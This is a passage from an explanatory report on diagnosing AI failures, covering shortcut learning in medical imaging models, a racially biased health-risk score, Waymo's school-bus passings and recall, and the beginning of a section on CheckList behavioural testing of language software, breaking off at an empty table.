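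To settle the matter, someone would have to train the same network several times on data with different shares of East Asian faces, keeping everything else fixed, as Albiero and colleagues did with men and women. Their results are a reason not to guess the outcome.

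## Medical models whose good results misled until a cause was found

Researchers still can't say why face recognition programs confuse some groups of people more than others, but they have found the causes of some failures in medical software. Some programs that read chest X-rays were recognising the hospital or the scanner, and a program meant to rank patients by medical need was ranking them by expected spending. Both kinds of program had looked accurate in ordinary tests, and in both cases finding the cause changed what a tester should do next.

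### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested whether neural networks that read X-rays work outside the hospitals that supplied their training images. They believed they were the first to do so. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested each on X-rays it had not been trained on.

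They reported the results as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike an error rate, the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. When the threshold was set low enough to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases in each place, the network raised a false alarm on 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia from the training hospitals and on 77% of those from Indiana.

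Even the 0.931 was misleading. When the researchers scored the two training hospitals separately, the same network had an AUC of only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It did better on the combined images because the hospital an X-ray came from was a strong clue to whether it showed pneumonia. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. If you pick one image with pneumonia and one without at random, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH about 73% of the time, and both come from the same hospital about 25% of the time. A program that ranks images by hospital alone gets all of the first kind of pair right and half of the second, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues built such a program, and it scored 0.861.

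A network can use the hospital this way only if the image reveals which hospital it came from. The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, which differs between hospitals. But the network didn't need the token. The researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

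A network also separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, without an error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the scanner was a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the difference between the scanners only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

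None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital to make its predictions. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
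|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more closely the hospital was linked to the diagnosis, the better the networks scored at the hospitals that had supplied the training images. Because the researchers changed only the split, this is good evidence that the split caused the inflated scores. The Indiana column is weaker evidence because only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the 95% intervals for its highest and lowest figures overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

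Shortcuts may not explain all of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815, because the Indiana data also differed in other ways. The Indiana patients were all outpatients, while most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. People labelled the Indiana images by hand, while at Mount Sinai software labelled an image positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. The two networks trained on a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital they were trained on.

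A tester who saw only the score of 0.931 would have had little reason to look further. Once the cause was known, testers could easily score each hospital, department and type of scanner separately, and distrust any pooled score that was higher than every separate score. Developers can also balance the disease rate between hospitals before training, which removed the gap in this experiment.

### Why a held-out test misses a shortcut

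Developers usually test a network on held-out images, which they set aside at random before training. This test misses shortcuts, which are features that go with the right answer in the training and test data but not everywhere the system is used.

Suppose a hospital tests two neural networks on 1,000 held-out X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Its staff used a portable scanner for 450 of the sick patients and 50 of the healthy ones. Network A bases its predictions on the lungs and makes 100 errors. Network B flags every portable image, whatever the lungs look like, so it misses 50 sick patients and wrongly flags 50 healthy ones. Both networks have an error rate of 10%.

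The random split guarantees this outcome for B because it keeps the link between the portable scanner and pneumonia about as strong in the test images as in the training images. A rule that worked on the training images therefore works on the test images too. A larger test would only measure the 10% more precisely.

The 10% is also correct for that hospital, as long as its staff keep using the scanners in the same way. If both networks are moved to a clinic with no portable scanner, B flags nobody and misses every case of pneumonia. If 1% of the clinic's patients have pneumonia, B's overall error rate falls to 1%, which looks like an improvement. The tester has to count errors on sick patients separately to see that B is useless.

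A tester who had recorded the type of scanner could have discovered B's flaw at the first hospital, because B misdiagnoses every sick patient scanned on the fixed scanner and every healthy patient scanned on the portable one, 100 patients in all. If the staff had used the portable scanner for all of the sick patients and none of the healthy ones, there would have been no such patients. B would then have had a perfect score, and no way of sorting the test images could have exposed the flaw.

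### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so several teams built datasets with those X-rays from one source and X-rays of other people from another. Any difference between the sources then matched the diagnosis perfectly, a problem the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) calls "worst-case confounding".

Three of the university's researchers rebuilt detectors of this kind and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021). According to their October 2020 preprint, the first dataset combined 408 images from an online collection of COVID-19 cases, many of them cropped from journal figures, with 112,120 NIH X-rays. The second came from the Valencia region of Spain and had 1,596 images from COVID-19 patients and 96,270 from other people.

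Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset. The Allen School describes this as accuracy "reduced by half", but that is roughly true only of the first networks' advantage over chance, which fell from 0.49 to 0.26.

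The researchers had expected the Spanish dataset to be safer because its COVID-19 images and its other images came from the same region. But the COVID-19 images came from several hospitals, while the others came from a single hospital in an earlier dataset.

They also tested other explanations for the drop. To see whether complex networks were more prone to shortcuts, they tried a simpler network and a logistic regression, and both had just as large a gap. They also checked whether the gap arose because the two datasets defined the disease differently. Journals tend to print X-rays with visible signs of illness, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. The researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

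To find the shortcuts, the researchers made saliency maps, which use the network's internal calculations to estimate how much each pixel affects the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the left-right markers, arrows drawn on the image, the corners of the image or the patient's diaphragm. A saliency map only suggests a cause, so they then edited the images.

In one test, the researchers swapped the left-right markers between an image from a COVID-19 patient and an image from someone else. With the new marker, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the second image rose from about one in a million to about one half. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the score more. On the COVID-19 patient's image, the marker swap lowered the score more than any random patch did, but the estimated probability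 was still almost 99%. The marker therefore strongly affected the scores for this pair of images, but the network also used other evidence, some of it possibly from the lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI, meaning methods such as saliency maps, should be a prerequisite for using such models on patients, but their results support a weaker claim. The Spanish images revealed the problem without these methods, and swapping the markers requires only black-box access. The maps saved time by suggesting where to look, but the researchers also found differences in the markers and image borders by averaging all the images in each collection, which does not involve the network.

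Now that the cause is known, a tester should check where the images with and without the disease came from before running the test. If each group has its own source, even a near-perfect score on held-out images is no evidence that the network detects the disease. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of these detectors was probably "rare or nonexistent", although several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, for purposes that remain unclear.

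### Networks with equal scores

Two training runs on the same data produce different networks because a network often starts from random weights and sees its training images in random order. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that this makes held-out scores less informative than developers assume.

They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The developer looks for a network with a low error rate on the population that supplied the training images, and uses the held-out test to check it. If many networks have nearly the same low error rate on that population, neither step gives any reason to prefer one of them, and the developer gets one by chance. These networks can have very different error rates at a hospital with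 a different population, as networks A and B did at the clinic.

To find out how common this is, D'Amour and colleagues ran production-grade training procedures for photographs, medical images, language and health records. They ran each procedure several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which include subgroup rates, tests on data from a different source, and paired queries. In all four areas, networks with equivalent held-out scores performed differently on the stress tests.

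Some shortcuts don't depend on chance in training. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor may have drawn the mark because of something the photograph doesn't show. The most accurate network on those photographs therefore has to use the ink, and every retrained version would have the same fault.

A tester can distinguish the two problems by training the network several times. If all the versions fail in the same way, the developer needs different data. If the failures vary, the developer can keep the data and choose a version that passes the stress tests. An outside auditor usually can't retrain the network. DeGrave's team could, and they allowed for this variation by creating and auditing hundreds of slightly different COVID-19 detectors, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect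 COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

### Shortcuts in current models

The pneumonia and COVID-19 networks are now old. Many developers today start with a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, and adapt it to a particular task. Shortcuts still occur in models built this way.

*RoentMod* (2025) introduced software that edits a chest X-ray to add signs of a chosen disease. Tests with these edited images showed that many publicly available models, including foundation models, treat signs of one disease as evidence of another. Diseases that tend to occur together at one hospital often occur together at others, so a test at a new hospital could easily miss this shortcut. Adding the edited images to the training data removed it.

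Foundation models for pathology, which analyse microscope images of tissue, also pick up signs of which hospital an image came from. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes how Kömen and colleagues tested 20 such models on 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. Several of the models grouped the images more by centre than by biology. When the researchers deliberately linked the centre to the diagnosis, models with more access to technical cues made more errors.

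The review warns that a model can contain information about the hospital without using it, which is why Zech and colleagues needed their experiment with the five sets of patients. It also reports Zhang's attempt to remove information about the hospital from a pathology model called UNI. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. But the review cautions that hospitals can also differ in how sick their patients are, so removing all information about the hospital may remove useful medical information.

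Other recent work covers cues that people can't see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites studies in which a patient's sex, age or race was an unintended predictor of the diagnosis in chest X-rays, mammograms, and images of the eye and brain. Nobody can swap such a cue between two images by hand, the way DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers. Researchers are still comparing ways to prevent shortcuts, for example in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), which lists scanner artefacts, hospital workflows and demographic imbalances among their sources.

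The RoentMod and pathology results show that shortcuts persist in current research models, but they do not measure how many of the commercial products that hospitals now use have the same fault.

### A health score that predicted spending

Many US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so they use commercial software to score patients and select those with the greatest need. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools.

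Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital that automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile. The researchers had the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients for 2013 to 2015.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, although the two groups should have been about equally ill if the score measured need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia in Black patients at equal scores, so the difference did not come from how doctors recorded diagnoses.

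To see how this affected enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software did not use race as an input, so removing race could not have fixed the problem. The researchers found the cause in the training target. The developer had fitted the model to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. As a predictor of spending, the score had hardly any racial bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

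The score predicted spending accurately but was a misleading measure of illness, because the relationship between the two differs by race. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicts spending correctly will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient.

To test this cause, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. Of the patients with the top 3% of scores, 14.1% were Black when the target was total spending, 21.0% when it was avoidable spending, such as on emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, as its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-spending model. But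 its top group had 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5% for the total-spending model.

The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the developer then tried a target that combined health with spending, without changing the rest of the model's design. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. That figure comes from existing records, and the effect on enrolment would also depend on the doctors. In the original data, 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that ignored race and picked patients at random from those with similar scores. The researchers credit the doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but by their own test the difference could easily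 be chance (p = 0.83).

The researchers did not settle why Black patients cost less, though they mention poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination as possible reasons. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) attributes the lower costs to systemic racism that impeded access to treatment, a more definite claim than the study's evidence supports. The developer could change the target without knowing why the costs were lower.

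To find this cause, the researchers needed black-box access to the model, knowledge of its training target, and medical records that measured illness separately from spending. They did not need to inspect the model's weights. An auditor with only the scores and the bills would have passed the software. Neither a larger sample nor a better statistical method would have helped as long as the test used spending as the correct answer. A tester should therefore first ask what the developer trained the model to predict, then compare the scores with a different measure of what the users want.

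### Whether testing at every hospital is enough

Hospitals can find some of these failures without knowing the causes by testing a program on their own patients before using it. If every hospital did this, one could argue that the causes wouldn't matter. Such testing is called external validation when the hospital played no part in the training. It revealed the false alarms in Indiana and the COVID-19 detectors' poor results in Spain, and the testers didn't need to know about markers or scanners beforehand. It also lets a hospital choose a threshold that suits its patients.

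Measuring how often a network misses a disease is expensive when the disease is rare. Suppose a hospital expects a network to miss about 5% of pneumonia cases and wants to measure that rate to within five percentage points. The textbook confidence interval requires about 73 patients with pneumonia. If 1% of X-rays show the disease, as in Indiana, the hospital has to collect about 7,300 X-rays and pay someone to label them, which a small hospital would struggle to do even once. The hospital needs another 7,300 for each type of scanner it wants to check separately, and it has to repeat the test for each new version of the network.

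Local testing also misses shortcuts that work everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show a tube. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It might do well at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients arriving at the emergency department, the patients who most need a diagnosis.

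DeGrave and colleagues make a similar point about COVID-19 detectors. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, with AUCs of about 0.95 or higher. If either feature was correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets, it would have raised the detectors' score on external data too. They conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of the disease. That may be true, but they measured how well networks can recognise these features, not how much the detectors used them.

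Researchers can look for such shortcuts by changing what counts as a positive case. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* tested its models at a second UK hospital trust and a hospital in Spain. It also relabelled some of the UK patients so that other kinds of pneumonia counted as positive. A detector that does better with the new labels is probably detecting pneumonia in general.

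Local testing would probably have missed the bias in the health score, because the industry normally compared such scores with spending, and the software would have passed that test at every hospital. The developer's check on 3.7 million patients was a much larger external validation than any hospital could run, and it found the same bias only because the researchers had already told the developer to look at illness.

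Finally, conditions at a hospital can change after a model is tested. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) examined a COVID-19 network at a single institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from February 2020 to February 2021 but 0.67 on a second set that ran until January 2022. The patients or the disease may have changed, or the first figure may have been partly due to a lucky choice of test patients. To investigate the difference, the researchers retrained the network in several ways and divided the original patients differently 200 times.

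If Mount Sinai moved the emergency department's scanners to the wards, a network that had linked the scanner to pneumonia would start making different errors, even though neither the network nor the patients had changed. A hospital that knows about the link can retest whenever it buys or moves a scanner, but one that has only last year's error rate has to retest on a schedule and may not find the new errors for months.

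## Driverless cars: rare failures, crash rates and stopped school buses

A hospital can test an X-ray program on thousands of stored images in a day, but serious failures of driverless cars are so rare that their makers have to count them over millions of miles on public roads. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven far enough to show that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Over the same period, its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses and kept doing so after Waymo changed the software.

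### 275 million miles without a death

US traffic kills about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no worse. Suppose the cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is e^(−λm). For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

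e^(−λm) = 0.05, so m = ln 20 / λ = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

This is the rule of three with miles in place of test cases. A single death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 578 million. Even a car with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and so of failing the test.

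Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count of miles to zero, as retraining does for any model. Waymo added 50 million miles between its last two quarterly safety reports, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). At that pace, a software version that lasted two months would cover about 33 million miles. If nobody died, a tester could conclude only that the version's death rate was below about 9 per 100 million miles, which is eight times the human rate.

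Companies avoid this problem by adding the miles driven before an update to those driven after it, which is reasonable if the update made nothing worse. To judge that, they need to know something about what the update changed and how the cars use it. Waymo itself says that an update in August 2025 made something worse.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

On its safety web page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is nearly the distance in the calculation, but Waymo's tables combine deaths with serious injuries. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes alone, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Less severe crashes are much more common, so comparing them takes fewer miles.

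| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo plots its intervals on graphs. The intervals in the table are based on back-calculated crash counts of about 183 for injuries, 80 for airbag deployments and only three for serious injuries or deaths. They don't include the uncertainty in the human benchmark.

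Waymo built the benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same cities, leaving out freeways. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the injury-crash rate for human drivers because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. That correction is uncertain, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

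Waymo produced these figures itself, although they follow methods from its peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a separate study of the types of crash driverless cars have, summarises two of those papers. The first of the two covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes, and the second covered 56.7 million.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In July 2026, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. With 64 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction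 is about 60% to 76%.

The two comparisons agree less well on individual cities. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes. In Austin, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, based on a small sample. The studies cover different years and count different kinds of crash, and Waymo's San Francisco benchmark may also be higher because it gives extra weight to busy areas. The overall advantage is well supported, but officials should be careful about applying it to a single city.

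The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists other limits that the IIHS researchers acknowledged. Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the study, and they often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Infobae reports another objection, that the average human-driven car is old and lacks automatic emergency braking, so the comparison may mostly measure the benefit of modern brakes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports some evidence against this from an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

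Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that dashboards of combined figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures. The failures involving stopped school buses are a good example.

### Who noticed the school buses

When a US school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must stop until the bus retracts the arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and past the stop arm, close to students getting off.

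The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, learned of the incident from news coverage and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA listed only one incident at that point, but in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) it judged the likelihood of earlier ones to be "high" because the cars had already driven more than 100 million miles.

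The school district in Austin had much better records. Its buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm, and the district reports the violations to the police. On 20 November its lawyer wrote to Waymo about 19 times its cars had passed stopped school buses since the start of the school year. In one case, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the car went by while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district established a failure pattern without access to Waymo's software and without setting up tests, because its buses' regular stops tested the cars every school day.

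The cameras record violations but not how many Waymo cars stopped correctly, so they cannot provide an error rate. On 3 December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo has said publicly only that its cars handle "thousands" of school bus encounters a week. If that means 2,000, the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the problem over about eight weeks come to roughly one per 1,300 encounters. The true rate could be several times higher, since many buses have no cameras.

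No car hit anyone, so none of these passings appear in Waymo's crash rates. Even if each of the roughly two dozen passings Austin had recorded by January 2026 had injured someone, Waymo's overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.76 injury crashes per million miles, still 80% below the human benchmark. An overall rate can stay low while the cars keep making the same dangerous mistake, if the situation that triggers it is rare in their driving.

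### The cause Waymo gave

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted on 10 December. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path.

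The timing is consistent with the release having caused the problem. Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September. The first case Waymo knows of was on 22 September, and it linked the problem to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. Its engineers found the behaviour in October, while investigating why its cars were passing school buses more often.

"More often" implies that the cars had sometimes done it before. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passings since May 2025, which was three months before the release. If any of the nine happened before the release, the release cannot have caused those. Waymo's 12 citations are also fewer than the 19 passings that Austin alone had documented. Either some of those passings led to no citation, or Waymo attributed some to another cause.

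Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Its software now prioritizes waiting for a stopped school bus over getting out of the way. The same release included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses.

A repair like this tests the explanation behind it. If the cars passed buses only because they were trying not to block them, they should have stopped doing so once Waymo changed that priority. But Waymo made several changes at once, so success would not have shown which one worked. The developer of the health score, by contrast, changed only the training target and could attribute the improvement to that change. Waymo could run a similar test in simulation by replaying recorded bus encounters on the old software with only the priority changed.

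### After the update

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company updated their software. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the Austin district counted five cases in November "after" the updates, but the rollout took until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* mentions a clearer case on 1 December, and the district reported others on 12 and 14 January. By late January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* put the total since the update at four or more.

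A Waymo spokesperson said that month that the company had seen "material improvement". Austin's count is consistent with this. It rose by 19 in about the first 13 weeks of the school year and by about five in the next nine, which included Thanksgiving and the winter holidays, so the rate fell from about 1.5 to 0.8 incidents per school week. With so few incidents, the drop could be due to chance, and nobody outside Waymo knows how many buses the cars met in each period.

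The best-documented case suggests that the problem had more than one cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot enforce its recommendations, describes the 12 January incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

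The car had correctly stopped, and it moved off because a person gave it the wrong answer. Changing how it weighs blocking a bus against waiting would not have prevented this. On the bus's camera, however, the incident would look much like those in September, in which a car stops and then drives on too soon, so no one could have told from a count of passings that the cause was different.

The November repair also may not have covered everything. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that Waymo's engineers were also working on how the cars recognise a bus's signals. The cause given in the recall report is different: a bad decision about a bus that the car was already stopping for.

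### The second federal investigation

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 vehicles and replaces the investigation of October 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

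Most of the passings came after the repair, partly because the cars drove more after it than before. If the passings began in mid-September 2025 and ended when the citations did, in mid-March, about nine school weeks fell before the end of the rollout and 14 after it. Waymo's weekly mileage was also about a third higher in early 2026 than in late 2025, so the cars would have met roughly twice as many school buses after the repair as before it. Most of the passings would then have come after the repair whether it had no effect or cut the rate of passings per encounter by almost half.

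If the cars kept passing buses after March without receiving citations, the repair could have prevented even more than half. The total number of incidents would help settle this, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that it is not public. NHTSA's disclosures show that the repair was incomplete, but not that it failed.

The NTSB's investigation also remains open. The board expected it to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, so its findings on the probable cause should appear in early 2027.

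### Total harm and the request to stop

The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked in an email on 24 November whether the company had stopped operating during those times or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

Waymo defends its record by saying that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed out that there had been no collisions and that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. Waymo's cars had committed two dozen by January, which suggests about 50 over a full school year, or 0.5% of the human total. They did better than human drivers only if they made up more than 0.5% of the traffic that met stopped buses. The threshold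 is higher if, as Peña also said, the district has since reduced the number of human violations. Waymo has the figures to check its claim but has not published them.

A stronger argument against a suspension is that it could increase total harm. Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices, argued after the IIHS study that the public should judge driverless cars on millions of miles of data and not on "a single viral video". In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he objected that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. On Waymo's Austin figures, human drivers have about 2.7 more injury crashes per million miles than its cars. A suspension that moved a million miles to human drivers would therefore lead to several injuries, while the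 school bus passings it prevented had so far injured nobody.

Robotaxis drive many of their miles empty between passengers, so people would not replace every robotaxi mile with a mile of ordinary driving, as this argument assumes. The argument also relies on the absence of collisions so far, but a few dozen passings are too few to rule out a serious risk. By the rule of three, 24 passings without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as one in eight. The real risk is probably far lower, since the cars still detect and avoid pedestrians, but if a car fails to do so, the victim is likely to be a child. Even if the argument is right about suspending the service, it doesn't justify leaving the fault unrepaired.

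Waymo itself restricted freeway driving in 2026 over another fault, this one involving construction zones, until it could identify and address the causes, according to its recall report to NHTSA (2026). It began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. Waymo needed to know only where the cars were failing to impose the restriction. The Austin district had given it the same information about school buses, including the hours of the day.

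## Language software tested by checklist: turning single errors into documented patterns

People who test language software can write rare cases themselves, hundreds at a time, whereas nobody could see whether Waymo's cars would wait for a stopped school bus until the cars met one. Errors in language software are therefore easy to collect, and most of the work is showing that an error belongs to a pattern and recording the pattern so that others can check it.

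### Three kinds of test

Sentiment analysis software rates a text as positive, negative or neutral. Its developers usually measure accuracy on held-out text, which can have the same shortcuts as the training text, just as held-out X-rays do. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a method called CheckList, which borrows from the way programmers test ordinary software. The tester lists abilities the task requires, such as coping with negation, typos or names, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

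- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and some word lists produce "I didn't love the food" and many similar sentences, all of them negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not alter the output. A tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba should get the same rating if it names Canada.
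- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output one way, if at all. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its rating more positive.

The second and third kinds of test don't require the tester to know the correct answer, because the tester compares two outputs with each other. All three kinds need only black-box access, so Ribeiro and colleagues could test commercial services they could not inspect.

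"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" reports tests run in November 2019 on services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews. The table gives some of the systems' failure rates.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
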